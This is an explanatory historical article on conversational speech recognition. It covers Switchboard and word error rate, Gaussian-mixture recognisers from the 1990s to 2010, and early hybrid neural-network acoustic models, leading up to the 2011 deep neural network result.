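# The 2011 deep neural network result on Switchboard conversational speech recognition

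## Switchboard, word error rate and the recognisers in use before 2011

In August 2011, Microsoft researchers Seide, Li and Yu reported in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that a speech recogniser built around a deep neural network, a statistical model with many layers of adjustable weights, had an error rate of 18.5% on a standard test of recorded telephone conversations. A recogniser of the type in general use until then, based on weighted sums of bell curves (Gaussian mixtures), had a rate of 27.4% on the same test.

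Speech recognition is the automatic conversion of speech into text. By 2011 researchers had worked on conversational speech for about twenty years, mostly using the Switchboard family of telephone recordings and measuring success by word error rate.

### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, a person first writes out what the speakers said. Software then lines up the recogniser's output with this reference transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). Word error rate, or WER, is the sum of these divided by N, the number of words in the reference:

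WER = (S + D + I) / N

Two strings of words can line up in more than one way. *The Rich Transcription Spring 2003 (RT-03S) Evaluation Plan* (2003), which set the rules for the test that Seide and colleagues later used, specifies that the software takes the alignment with the fewest errors.

One Switchboard speaker, recalling smog alerts in California, said that people had to "stay indoors for so many hours with an air conditioner". Suppose a recogniser returns "stay indoors for so many powers with air conditioner on". It has substituted "powers" for "hours", deleted "an" and inserted "on". Three errors over ten spoken words give a WER of 30%. WER counts every error equally, so the harmless loss of "an" counts as much as "powers", which ruins the sense. WER can also exceed 100%, because insertions add errors without adding to the number of spoken words.

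In the March 2000 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST, the best single system came from Cambridge University. Its word error rate over 42,993 reference words was 25.4%, made up of 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions (NIST, 2000). The scoring software ignores capital letters and treats variant spellings as one word. Under the 2003 rules, a recogniser is not penalised for omitting an "um" or a broken-off word. A homophone with the wrong spelling counts as an error.

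The fall from 27.4% to 18.5% is an absolute reduction of 8.9 percentage points. Seide and colleagues give the relative reduction, 8.9 / 27.4, as 33%. The two measures can rank results differently. A fall from 10% to 6% is a smaller absolute reduction, at 4 points, but a larger relative one, at 40%.

### The recordings

Texas Instruments collected Switchboard in the early 1990s with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Godfrey and Holliman (1993) report in *Switchboard-1 Release 2* that it contains about 2,400 conversations, or about 260 hours of speech, among 543 speakers from all parts of the United States. A volunteer dialled in and entered a personal code. A computer then chose one of about 70 topics, such as fishing, the federal budget or drug testing at work, rang a second volunteer who had signed up for that hour, and connected the two. They could get acquainted before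 the caller pressed a button to start recording. No two people talked to each other more than once.

Most volunteers earned $5 a call, according to the user's manual, *SWITCHBOARD*, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that distributes speech recordings to researchers. The volunteers were unrepresentative of the country. About nine in ten had a college education, and the South Midland dialect area was heavily overrepresented because many volunteers were Texas Instruments employees, their relatives or people who lived nearby.

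Switchboard was originally meant for training and testing systems that identify a speaker by voice, according to *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003). Researchers later adopted it for work on transcription. The first transcripts had an error rate above 10%, according to OpenSLR, a site that hosts speech data, and Mississippi State University later produced corrected ones. Published figures for the amount of speech range from 240 to about 300 hours, probably because research groups trimmed the silences differently.

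Two other collections are often used alongside Switchboard. CallHome consists of calls between relatives or close friends, who could talk about anything. Fisher, like Switchboard, recorded strangers talking about assigned topics, but on a much larger scale. Cieri, Miller and Walker (2004), in *The Fisher Corpus*, describe 16,454 calls, totalling 2,742 hours of audio, which the consortium collected in just over eleven months. Transcription was the bottleneck because careful work takes about 20 hours for each hour of one speaker's channel. The project therefore used a quicker method that took 6 hours per hour of speech, and transcribers completed about 2,000 hours in less than a year. Early experiments suggested that recognisers trained on the rougher transcripts performed just as well.

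### The test sets

NIST ran a series of evaluations on calls that had not been used to build the competing systems, and researchers kept using two of its test sets long afterwards.

| Test set | Part | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00 (2000) | SWB | 20 Switchboard calls between strangers | 2.1 hours, 21,400 words |
| Hub5'00 (2000) | CallHome | 20 calls between family and friends | 1.6 hours, 21,600 words |
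| RT03S (2003) | FSH | 36 five-minute excerpts from Fisher | about 3 hours |
| RT03S (2003) | SW | 36 five-minute excerpts from Switchboard calls on mobile phones | about 3 hours |

The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* describes the make-up of the first set, and *2003 NIST Rich Transcription Evaluation Data*, by Fiscus, Doddington and colleagues (2007), describes that of the second. The 2011 figures of 27.4% and 18.5% are for FSH.

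Error rates from different parts are not comparable, even for the same recogniser. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reported 8.0% on SWB and 14.1% on CallHome. Error rates can differ just as much between collections that all carry the Switchboard name. Hain and colleagues used one set of models on their development data and measured 17.6% on the original Switchboard calls, 32.4% on a second Switchboard collection and 32.7% on mobile calls. The gap between the original calls and the other two collections is far larger than the gap between the two recognisers of 2011.

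The mix also changed from year to year. The 1997 test paired the second Switchboard collection with CallHome, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *1997 HUB5 English Evaluation*. By 2002 CallHome had been dropped, and the Consortium's *2002 Rich Transcription Broadcast News and Conversational Telephone Speech* lists equal numbers of excerpts from three Switchboard collections, including one of mobile phone calls. Even the same entry in the same year can be reported with two different error rates. Cambridge's 25.4% in 2000 covers the whole test, while Saon and colleagues quote Cambridge's result that year as 19.3%, which is the rate on the SWB half. A rate "on Switchboard" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the year and which half of the test it covers.

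### Why conversation is harder than reading aloud

By the mid-1990s the best recognisers had word error rates below 10% on sentences read aloud in a quiet room, and roughly 40% on Switchboard. Lippmann (1997) gives these figures in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* and describes an experiment by Mitch Weintraub in which volunteers held Switchboard-like conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The recogniser's word error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings. The words were the same both times, so the manner of speaking accounts for nearly half of the errors on the conversations. People in casual talk run words together and swallow syllables that they would pronounce when reading.

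The remaining 28.8% is about three times the rate for sentences read in a quiet room, partly because of the telephone. Switchboard audio has 8,000 samples a second, so it contains nothing above 4,000 hertz, and Hain and colleagues used only the band from 125 to 3,800. Much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" lies higher than that. Cieri and colleagues cite echo, noise and the variety of handsets as further problems. Switchboard speakers also start a sentence, drop it and start another ("not in Te-, well not in Dallas"), and they talk over each other, so the patterns of written English are a poor guide to the next word.

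### How a Gaussian-mixture recogniser works

Nearly all large recognisers before 2011 followed the same plan. Given the audio X, the recogniser searches for the most probable sequence of words W, which by Bayes' rule is the W that maximises

p(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor, from the acoustic model, measures how well the sound fits the words. The second, from the language model, measures how likely the words are regardless of the sound. The 2011 neural network was used in the acoustic model.

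The system that Hain and colleagues built at Cambridge for NIST's 2002 evaluation, where it had the lowest error rate, is a good example of the recognisers in use before 2011. It first cuts the audio into short overlapping windows called frames, each typically 25 milliseconds long. A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so a second of speech yields 100. The system then reduces each frame to a vector of 39 numbers. Thirteen describe the energy and the broad shape of the frequency spectrum, thirteen describe how fast those are changing, and thirteen describe how fast that change is changing.

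A pronunciation lexicon lists each word as a string of phones, the basic sounds of a language. English has about 40 phones. The Cambridge lexicon had 55,449 words, with an average of 1.1 to 1.2 pronunciations each. A recogniser cannot output a word that is missing from its lexicon, but this was a small problem because such words made up 0.54% of the 2002 test.

**Hidden Markov models.** Each phone has a hidden Markov model (HMM), a short chain of states, usually three, for the beginning, middle and end of the sound. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves on to the next, with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own distribution over the feature vectors that it can produce. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the vectors. A slow vowel and a hurried one fit the same model, since the slow one simply spends more frames in each state.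 For a path of states s₁, s₂, … through the frames x₁, x₂, …, the probability is a product over frames:

p(X, s) = ∏ₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × p(xₜ | sₜ)

The formula treats each frame as independent of its neighbours once the state is known. In real speech, neighbouring frames still depend on each other, and the rate-of-change numbers in the vector partly compensate for this.

**Tied triphones.** A phone's sound depends on the phones around it, so the "a" in "man" is not quite the "a" in "cat". Recognisers therefore model triphones, each a phone together with its left and right neighbours. But 40 phones give 64,000 possible triphones and, at three states each, 192,000 states, many of which occur rarely or never in the training speech. Similar contexts therefore share a state. A decision tree sorts the contexts by phonetic properties, such as whether the phone on the left is a nasal, and all the contexts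 that reach the same leaf use one tied triphone state, or senone. The Cambridge system had about 6,000 senones. Saon and colleagues recall that, with Gaussian mixtures, using more than about 10,000 did not improve accuracy.

**Gaussian mixtures.** What remains is p(x | s), the probability of a frame's vector x in a given tied state s. No single bell curve can cover all the voices, accents and telephone lines that one state has to deal with, so the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) adds up several:

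p(x | s) = Σₘ cₘ × N(x; μₘ, σ²ₘ)

Here N is a bell curve in 39 dimensions with mean μₘ and variance σ²ₘ, and the weights cₘ add up to 1. Each state has its own weights, means and variances. Hain and colleagues got their lowest error rate with 28 curves per state. Across 6,000 states, that makes about 168,000 curves, each with 39 means, 39 variances and a weight, or some 13 million numbers to estimate. To keep the total down, the model includes a separate variance for each dimension of a curve but no correlations between dimensions. Since the features are correlated, the Cambridge group first applied a linear transformation to remove most of the correlations.

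Basic training adjusts all these numbers to make the training recordings as probable as possible under their transcripts. It alternates between estimating which states probably produced each frame and refitting each state's curves to the frames assigned to it. Systems of the 2000s added discriminative training, which raises the score of the correct transcript relative to competing transcripts, and speaker adaptation, which adjusts the models or features to one voice. The GMM recogniser with the 27.4% word error rate used discriminative training. It was "single-pass, speaker-independent", meaning that it went through the audio once and had no speaker adaptation.

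**The language model.** P(W) usually comes from counts of short word sequences. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it:

P(W) = ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁)

Transcribing telephone calls is expensive, so there is little conversational text for training language models. The Cambridge group trained its main model on 6.2 million words of transcripts and combined it with a model trained on 204 million words of broadcast news and a small one trained on mobile calls. This reduced perplexity, roughly the number of words left to choose from at each point, from 77 to 64 on the 2002 test. Lippmann lists perplexities of 80 to 150 for Switchboard and 45 to 160 for read business news, so conversation was not obviously harder to predict word by word, despite its broken grammar. Together with Weintraub's experiment, this suggests that most of the difficulty was in recognising the sounds, which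 is the acoustic model's job.

The recogniser cannot search for the best transcript by scoring every possible word sequence, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. Instead, the Viterbi algorithm moves through the audio frame by frame and keeps only the best-scoring path into each state. It can safely discard the other paths into that state because any continuation would add the same score to all of them. In practice the recogniser also drops any path whose score falls far below the best. The result is either a single transcript or a lattice, a compact graph of the plausible alternatives, which a slower and more detailed model can then rescore. The Cambridge system used several such rescoring stages.

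### Forced alignment

The same machinery can run with the words already given, a procedure called forced alignment. The lexicon turns a known transcript into a chain of phones, and then of tied states, so the Viterbi algorithm only has to find when each state begins and ends. The makers of Switchboard used a procedure of this kind to time every word in the corpus. The Linguistic Data Consortium manual includes a sample in which the smog-alert speaker's "indoors" starts at 26.48 seconds and lasts 0.44 seconds, or 44 frames.

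Forced alignment gives each frame one label, the tied triphone state that produced it according to the recogniser. Three hundred hours of speech contain more than 100 million frames, too many to label by hand. A neural network trained to predict the state from the audio needs these labels, and they came from a GMM recogniser. In 2015 Saon and colleagues still took their networks' training targets from a system with 300,000 Gaussians, and they named a strong GMM baseline as one of the things that helped.

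## Gaussian-mixture systems on Switchboard, 1992 to 2010

Reported word error rates on telephone conversations fell from about 78% in 1993 to about 15% in 2004, and the leading recognisers throughout this period used Gaussian mixtures. The size of the fall is only approximate because the two figures come from different recordings. Several groups ran an old system and a new one on the same calls, which gives a better measure of how fast recognition improved. NIST held its last official test on telephone conversations in late 2004. By 2010, a widely discussed essay was claiming that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001.

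### Early systems and Dragon's gains of 1996–97

The 78% figure comes from a 1993 experiment at Dragon Systems, a Massachusetts company known for dictation software. Hain and colleagues point out that Dragon was mainly trying to identify topics and speakers, and that it trained on only a small part of Switchboard, so 1993 methods could probably have done better. By 1995 an IBM recogniser had reached 43%, according to Saon and colleagues.

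Dragon had a similar word error rate in 1996, 43.9% on 20 sides of Switchboard conversations, and lowered it to 34.3% on the same 20 sides a year later. In *Progress in Recognizing Conversational Telephone Speech*, Peskin, Gillick and colleagues measured what each change contributed. The rows below use two different language models, so they are not a single cumulative sequence.

| Change | WER before | WER after |
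|---|---|---|
| New search module | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| A frame every 10 ms instead of every 20 | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| Training speech from 60 to 170 hours | 41.4% | 39.9% |
| Up to 20 Gaussians per state instead of 16 | 39.9% | 39.4% |
| Adaptation to the speaker | 39.4% | 36.8% |
| Vocabulary from 10,000 to 22,000 words | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| Newspaper text added to the language model | 39.2% | 38.3% |

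The gains from the individual steps add up to 10.2 points, close to the combined system's gain of 9.6. The largest came from processing every frame during recognition, which took more computing time. Dragon had always trained its models on frames 10 milliseconds apart but skipped every other frame during recognition to save time. This shortcut had reduced accuracy only slightly on read speech, but it reduced accuracy by 3.5 points on conversational speech, which varies much more in speed.

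Peskin and colleagues wrote that accuracy was improving "at a rate that gives no evidence of declining". The 34.3% word error rate probably understates the system's error, since Dragon had used the same 20 conversation sides to choose some of its settings. The system's word error rate was 39.1% on an independent set of 20 sides and 50.3% on CallHome, which it had not been trained on.

### Removing the differences between speakers

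A recogniser that must work for all speakers needs bell curves wide enough to cover the differences between their voices, and the wide curves of similar sounds overlap. Several of the main techniques of the period therefore made different speakers' speech more alike before the acoustic model scored it.

Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) is the simplest. A long vocal tract has lower resonances than a short one, so the same vowel appears at different frequencies in different people's speech. VTLN stretches or compresses each speaker's frequency scale by a single factor, usually between about 0.8 and 1.2. The software makes a rough transcript, lines it up with the audio, then tries a range of factors and keeps the one that makes the audio most probable. When Hain and colleagues applied VTLN only to the test speech, the word error rate fell from 42.1% to 41.1%. Applying it to the training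 speech as well reduced the rate to 38.0%, presumably because the model's curves no longer had to cover the full range of voices.

Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) has more freedom. It shifts the means of the Gaussians towards the current speaker with a linear transformation:

μ′ = Aμ + b

The software chooses A and b to maximize the probability of the speaker's audio given an uncorrected first-pass transcript. Dragon used a simplified version of this method for speaker adaptation. One side of a typical Switchboard conversation provided only about two minutes of speech, and Peskin and colleagues got their best results with two transformations, roughly one for vowels and one for consonants. In an early test, seven transformations did worse than one because there was too little speech to estimate so many.

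Feature-space MLLR (fMLLR, also called constrained MLLR) applies the transformation to the audio features and leaves the model alone:

x′ = Ax + b

With 39 features per frame, A and b contain 1,560 numbers, while VTLN uses only one, so fMLLR can also correct for the effects of a handset or telephone line. Researchers can also apply fMLLR to every training speaker, which is one form of speaker adaptive training. Gains from different techniques often overlapped. At Cambridge, adapting to the training speakers in this way reduced the word error rate by 0.5 points with ordinary training but by only 0.1 points with discriminative training.

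Heteroscedastic linear discriminant analysis (HLDA) also transforms the features, but in the same way for every speaker. The Cambridge version starts with 52 numbers per frame, the usual 39 plus 13 third derivatives over time. It finds 39 combinations of these whose distributions differ between HMM states and discards the remaining 13, whose distributions are nearly the same in every state. It also removes most of the correlations between features. HLDA reduced Cambridge's word error rate from 35.1% to 33.3% on a set of development calls. A transformation that only removed correlations achieved 1.4 of those 1.8 points.

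### Training against competing transcripts

Basic training raises the score of the correct transcript but ignores wrong transcripts, whose scores may rise just as much. This matters because the Gaussian model does not describe speech exactly and training data is limited. Researchers therefore looked for training methods aimed more directly at recognition.

Maximum mutual information (MMI) training maximises the probability of the correct transcript relative to all the alternatives. For training utterances Xᵣ with transcripts Wᵣ, the quantity to maximise is

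F = Σᵣ log [ p(Xᵣ | Wᵣ)^κ P(Wᵣ) / Σ_W p(Xᵣ | W)^κ P(W) ]

The sum in the denominator formally runs over every possible word sequence W, but in practice it covers only the transcripts in a lattice that an existing recogniser produces for each training utterance. The exponent κ is a small fraction that flattens the scores, so that more than one or two competing transcripts contribute significantly to the sum. Cambridge also weakened the language model during training, so that separating similar-sounding words depended more on the acoustic model.

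MMI had already been used on tasks with small vocabularies, but applying it to hundreds of hours of speech took a lot of computation. In 2000 Woodland and Povey trained on up to 265 hours, the largest use of discriminative training in speech recognition that they knew of. In Cambridge's later experiments with those 265 hours, MMI reduced the word error rate on NIST's 1998 test from 45.6% to 41.4%. On the training speech it reduced the rate much more, from 47.2% to 35.8%, so much of the improvement did not carry over to new speakers.

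One weakness of MMI is its sensitivity to outliers. An utterance that the recogniser gets hopelessly wrong has a very low probability, and its logarithm can dominate the sum. Minimum phone error (MPE) training replaces the logarithm with an average accuracy:

F = Σᵣ Σ_W P(W | Xᵣ) × A(W, Wᵣ)

Here A is the number of correct phones in transcript W minus the number of inserted ones, and P(W | Xᵣ) is the model's probability for W, scaled as in MMI. A mostly correct transcript gets most of the possible score, and an utterance the model has almost no chance of recognising contributes little, however its parameters are adjusted. MPE brought the word error rate down further, to 40.8%, but it overfitted easily. In a smaller experiment with 68 hours of speech, plain MPE raised the rate from about 46.5% to 50.7%. MPE lowered the rate, to 43.1%, only when the Cambridge group moved each Gaussian partway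 back towards its ordinary estimate.

### Cambridge, 1998 to 2002

Cambridge's system had a word error rate of 39.5% in the September 1998 evaluation. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, by Hain, Woodland and colleagues, reports that Cambridge's March 2000 system scored 35.0% on the same calls. It attributes the largest part of this 11% relative reduction to MMI training.

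The same system's official result of 25.4% in 2000 (19.3% on SWB, 31.4% on CallHome) was for new calls. This was 14.1 points lower than the official 1998 result, but only 4.5 points of the fall came from the better system. The other 9.6 came from the new calls being easier, perhaps because the Switchboard speakers hesitated less and the recordings had less noise.

Over the next two years, changes in the tests made progress look smaller than it was. Cambridge again had the lowest error rate in 2001, with 24.6% (Woodland, Hain and colleagues, 2001), and in 2002, with 23.9%. The 2002 figure was only 1.5 points below the 25.4% of 2000, but the 2002 test included mobile calls. *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard System* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002) compares all three years' systems on the SWB calls from 2000. The word error rates were 19.3%, 18.3% and 16.4%, a relative reduction of 15%.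 Cambridge used these calls for development, which may have helped the later systems, but probably only a little, because the 2002 system did about as well on the unseen 2002 test (23.9%) as on the full development set (24.2%).

Other groups were well behind. NIST (2000) measured word error rates of 29.0% for AT&T, 29.1% for BBN, 30.2% for SRI and 49.1% for Mississippi State University. Dragon submitted its 1998 evaluation system unchanged, and it scored 30.0%, about as well as the new systems from AT&T, BBN and SRI. The best system's results therefore show faster progress than most groups were making.

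Part of Cambridge's lead came from combining several recognisers. The simplest method, ROVER, aligns their transcripts and takes a vote on each word. Cambridge instead used confusion networks, which list the competing words at each position in the utterance with their probabilities. The software aligns the networks from all the recognisers, merges them and picks the most probable word at each position. This works only if the recognisers make different mistakes, so the 2002 system included models without HLDA and models with a single pronunciation per word. The best of its six outputs had a word error rate of 25.7% on the development calls, and combining all six reduced it to 24.2%.

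The full 2002 system ran at about 320 times real time on processors of the day, so a five-minute call took nearly 27 hours. A faster version, which ran at ten times real time, had an error rate of 27.0%, slightly better than the previous year's full system (27.3%).

### The EARS programme, 2002 to 2004

From 2002 to 2004 DARPA funded the Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text (EARS) programme, which covered telephone conversations and broadcast news and supplied participants with the Fisher recordings. The best entry in the 2003 evaluation had a word error rate of 20.4%. IBM's system for the 2004 evaluation scored 16.1% on the 2003 test, a relative reduction of 21%, and 15.2% on the 2004 test. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues describe the system in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*.

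They considered its most important new technique to be fMPE, which applies the MPE criterion to the features. For each frame, the system computes how well the sound fits each of 100,000 Gaussians and combines the results with those from neighbouring frames. This produces a vector h of 700,000 numbers, most of them zero or close to it. A matrix M turns the vector into a small correction to the ordinary features x:

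y = x + Mh

M starts at zero, which leaves the features unchanged, and training then adjusts it step by step to raise the expected phone accuracy. Because h depends on where the frame lies in acoustic space, the correction can differ from one kind of sound to another, unlike a single linear transformation such as HLDA, which is the same for every frame. On the 2003 test, the word error rate was 22.1% with basic training, 20.6% with MPE and 19.2% with fMPE and MPE together. Chen and colleagues compared fMPE with the neural networks that some other groups were using to transform features.

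Another 1.6 points came from wider context. IBM's tied states depended on three neighbouring phones on each side, compared with two in an otherwise similar system. Building the search graph the obvious way would have required about 370 billion links, so IBM's researchers developed methods that kept the graph small enough for a machine with 6 gigabytes of memory.

The finished system made several passes over each call. Its speaker-independent first pass had a word error rate of 28.0% on the 2003 test. A second model, adapted to the speaker with the first transcript, reached 19.7%, and a third, larger model, adapted with the second transcript, reached 17.4%. A larger language model and a confusion network lowered the rate to 16.1%. Adapting one model with a different model's transcript is called cross-adaptation, and it combines systems without a vote. In a separate test, cross-adaptation had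 an error rate of 21.0%, compared with 21.4% for adapting a model to its own output, probably because a model is less likely to reinforce mistakes it would not have made.

BBN, an American research company, and LIMSI, a French laboratory, built a joint system. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues report in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that it reduced the word error rate on the programme's progress test from 17.5% in 2003 to 13.5% in 2004. It also cut processing time from 480 times real time to 18.

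### More data or better methods

The gains of 2004 coincided with a large increase in training speech. Chen and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude, but their own comparison, between 360 and 2,100 hours, is about sixfold. That increase alone reduced one IBM system's word error rate on the 2003 test from 30.2% to 25.9%, a relative reduction of 14%. About half of the improvement came from the acoustic model and half from the language model, which benefited from the additional transcripts.

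BBN also measured the effects of the Fisher transcripts and the Fisher audio separately on the 2003 test. With 370 hours of speech and no Fisher transcripts in the language model, the word error rate was 24.6%. Adding Fisher transcripts to the language model reduced it to 23.3%. Adding Fisher audio to the acoustic model's training data instead reduced it to 23.0%, and adding both reduced it to 21.5%. The relative reduction from adding both was about the same on the Switchboard half of the test (13%) as on the Fisher half (12%), so the gain did not come only from matching the style of the Fisher calls.

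Chen and colleagues judged that data and new methods had contributed about equally to IBM's progress. In BBN's list of gains since 2003, the Fisher data accounts for 3.5 of 5.1 points. In LIMSI's list, the Fisher data and the larger models it made possible account for 2.5 of roughly 5 points. Between half and two-thirds of the improvement in 2004 probably came from data.

The gains from data and from methods are hard to separate because each depended on the other. BBN nearly doubled the number of Gaussians when it added the Fisher audio, and the smaller training set probably could not have supported so many. Hain and colleagues found that MMI reduced the word error rate by about 6% in relative terms with 68 hours of training speech and about 10% with 265. More data also brought diminishing returns. In earlier Cambridge experiments, tripling the training speech from 20 hours reduced the word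 error rate by more than 4 points, but tripling it again reduced it by only 1.6. Part of the first reduction came from adding CallHome speech, since the test also included speech of that kind.

The same-test comparisons give the following picture of the period.

| Years | Systems | Test | WER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | Dragon | 20 Switchboard conversation sides | 43.9% → 34.3% | 22% |
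| 1998–2000 | Cambridge | NIST 1998 test | 39.5% → 35.0% | 11% |
| 2000–02 | Cambridge | Hub5'00, SWB half | 19.3% → 16.4% | 15% |
| 2003–04 | Best 2003 entry, then IBM | NIST 2003 test | 20.4% → 16.1% | 21% |
| 2003–04 | BBN/LIMSI | EARS progress test | 17.5% → 13.5% | 23% |

The leading groups removed a fifth of the errors in each of the two best years of this period and roughly a tenth in most of the others, so "slow" describes it poorly. The two best years had unusual help, from extra computing at Dragon and from the Fisher recordings in 2004. The period may have its reputation for slowness because the gains came from many small improvements. No single method in these papers removed much more than a tenth of the errors, and a group had to combine many methods to lead an evaluation. Even in 2004, the best system got about one word in seven wrong.

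### From the end of EARS to 2010

NIST last tested recognisers on telephone conversations in October 2004. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the tests of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 all used speech recorded in meetings. DARPA had moved its funding to GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), a programme that aimed to interpret large volumes of speech and text in several languages.

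Chen and colleagues found that fMPE reduced errors by 5 to 10% beyond MPE on Mandarin broadcast news and on speeches in the European Parliament. In 2008 Daniel Povey, who had worked on MPE at Cambridge and fMPE at IBM, and colleagues published boosted MMI (BMMI), a refinement of MMI. It multiplies each competitor's term in the MMI denominator by e^(−b·A(W, Wᵣ)), where b is a positive constant and A(W, Wᵣ) is the phone accuracy of the competitor W against the reference transcript Wᵣ. Transcripts with more errors therefore get more weight, and the correct transcript has to outscore them by a wider margin. The Gaussian-mixture recogniser with the 27.4% word error rate in the 2011 comparison used BMMI.

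In early May 2010, the writer Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* that the field of speech recognition had failed (Fortner, 2010). He wrote that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, and that adding data or computing power made no difference. He also wrote that DARPA withdrew after accuracy had plateaued, that NIST stopped testing conversational speech after 2002, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked again in 2006 and found nothing changed. The essay spread quickly, and *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, on the programming blog Coding Horror, repeated its main claims.

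Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. Pieraccini agreed that DARPA had cut some funding in 2001, mainly for spoken dialogue systems, but attributed the later change of priorities to the September 11 attacks. Pieraccini also said that an accuracy figure means nothing without a defined task, and that commercial systems tuned for narrow tasks were right more than 90% of the time. This is a fair defence of speech products, but it does not address Fortner's claim about open conversation. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* noted that Fortner was mostly writing about stalled research accuracy. Readers of the economics blog EconLog (2010) also discussed the essay, and one passed on Jeff Foley's argument that recognition was still improving.

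The evaluation results contradict Fortner on the years just after 2001. An accuracy of 80% is roughly a 20% word error rate, close to Cambridge's 19.3% on the SWB calls in 2000. By 2002 Cambridge had reduced that to 16.4%. NIST tested telephone speech again in 2003 and 2004, while DARPA funded EARS throughout, and errors on the 2003 test fell by a fifth in a year. Adding data also helped substantially in the IBM and BBN experiments.

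Fortner may have been closer to the truth about 2005 to 2010. In 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM placed the height of Gaussian-mixture technology at the 15.2% error rate of 2004, and they named no later Gaussian-mixture system with a lower rate. There were good reasons for progress on English telephone speech to slow. The Fisher collection had supplied at least half of the gains of 2004, and another sixfold increase in training data would have required more than 10,000 hours of transcribed calls. The annual contest had also ended, which removed much of the incentive to build an elaborate multi-pass system for this one task. Official measurement stopped while error rates were still falling quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent plateau was due to a limit of the Gaussian-mixture approach and how much to a loss of interest in the task. Pieraccini ended his reply by hoping that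 "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better recipe.

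## Neural networks in speech recognition before 2011

Researchers first combined neural networks with hidden Markov models in the late 1980s, using the network as the acoustic model. By 1990, Morgan, Wooters and colleagues had tested the method on German and were moving on to English, as they described in *Continuous speech recognition on the resource management database using connectionist probability estimation*. ("Connectionist" was then a common word for neural-network methods.) These networks performed better than simple Gaussian-mixture systems but worse than elaborate ones. They were slow to train, and researchers saw no practical way to give one network thousands of tied triphone states as outputs.

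### The hybrid recogniser

In a hybrid recogniser, a network replaces the Gaussian mixtures, while the HMMs, lexicon, language model and Viterbi search stay as they were. The network takes in numbers that describe the sound and returns a probability for each phone. Between inputs and outputs is a layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

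y = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Here the xᵢ are the inputs, and training adjusts the weights wᵢ and the constant b. The output units do the same with the values of the hidden units. For each training frame, the correct phone has a target of 1 and every other phone a target of 0. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how each weight affects the difference between outputs and targets, and training then changes every weight slightly to reduce that difference.

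Hervé Bourlard and C. J. Wellekens proved that the outputs of such a network estimate the probability of each phone given the sound, if training finds the best possible weights. An HMM needs the probability of the sound given the phone, and dividing each output by that phone's share of the training frames gives a workable substitute.

*Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) describes a complete system from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) and SRI International. Its network took 26 features from each of nine frames, the current one and four on either side, for a total of 234 inputs. It had about 1,000 hidden units, 69 outputs (one per phone) and some 300,000 weights. SRI's Gaussian-mixture recogniser, Decipher, supplied the frame labels by forced alignment. Training took one to two days on a purpose-built machine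 with 16 signal processors. It would have taken months on an ordinary workstation, which did the necessary arithmetic about 100 times more slowly.

One advantage of the network was that it could make use of the nine-frame window. The usual Gaussian mixtures gain little from a wide window because they don't model correlations between inputs, but a network can model them. Its training is also discriminative, since it lowers the probabilities of wrong phones.

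Renals and colleagues tested the system on Resource Management, a set of read sentences with a 991-word vocabulary, using a grammar that lists which words can follow each word. The table gives word error rates on three sets of 300 sentences.

| Acoustic model | Feb 1991 | Sep 1992, first set | Sep 1992, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 69 phones without context | 11.0% | – | – |
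| Network, 69 phones without context | 5.8% | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, over 3,000 phones in context | 3.8% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| Network and context-dependent mixtures combined | 3.2% | 7.7% | 5.7% |

When neither model used context, the network made about half as many errors as the Gaussian system. Some of that advantage probably came from discriminative training, which the Gaussian system lacked. Once the Gaussian system modelled phones in context, it made fewer errors than the network on all three sets. Combining the two removed another 16% to 24% of the errors, so the network had captured information that the Gaussian system missed.

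### Splitting up context dependence

The obvious next step was to give the network one output for every phone in every context. With N phones and D contexts this requires N × D outputs, and Renals and colleagues wrote that the approach "scales badly". The alternative was to split the probability into two factors and estimate each separately:

P(phone, context | x) = P(context | x) × P(phone | context, x)

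Franco, Cohen and colleagues took this approach in the early 1990s, in *Context-Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation in a Hybrid HMM-Neural Net Speech Recognition System*. They sorted a phone's possible neighbours into eight broad classes on the left and eight on the right, mainly by where in the mouth a speaker makes the sound. The first state of each phone depended on the left class, the last state on the right class, and any middle state on neither. A single hidden layer fed 17 separate output layers, one for each class and one for the middle states, and each output layer had 69 units. The network had about 1.4 million weights.

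To train it, they first built an ordinary network without context and copied its weights into every output layer. They then froze the hidden layer and trained each output layer only on frames from its own context. Training ended when accuracy on held-out speech stopped rising, so the output layers kept much of what the original network had learned from all the contexts.

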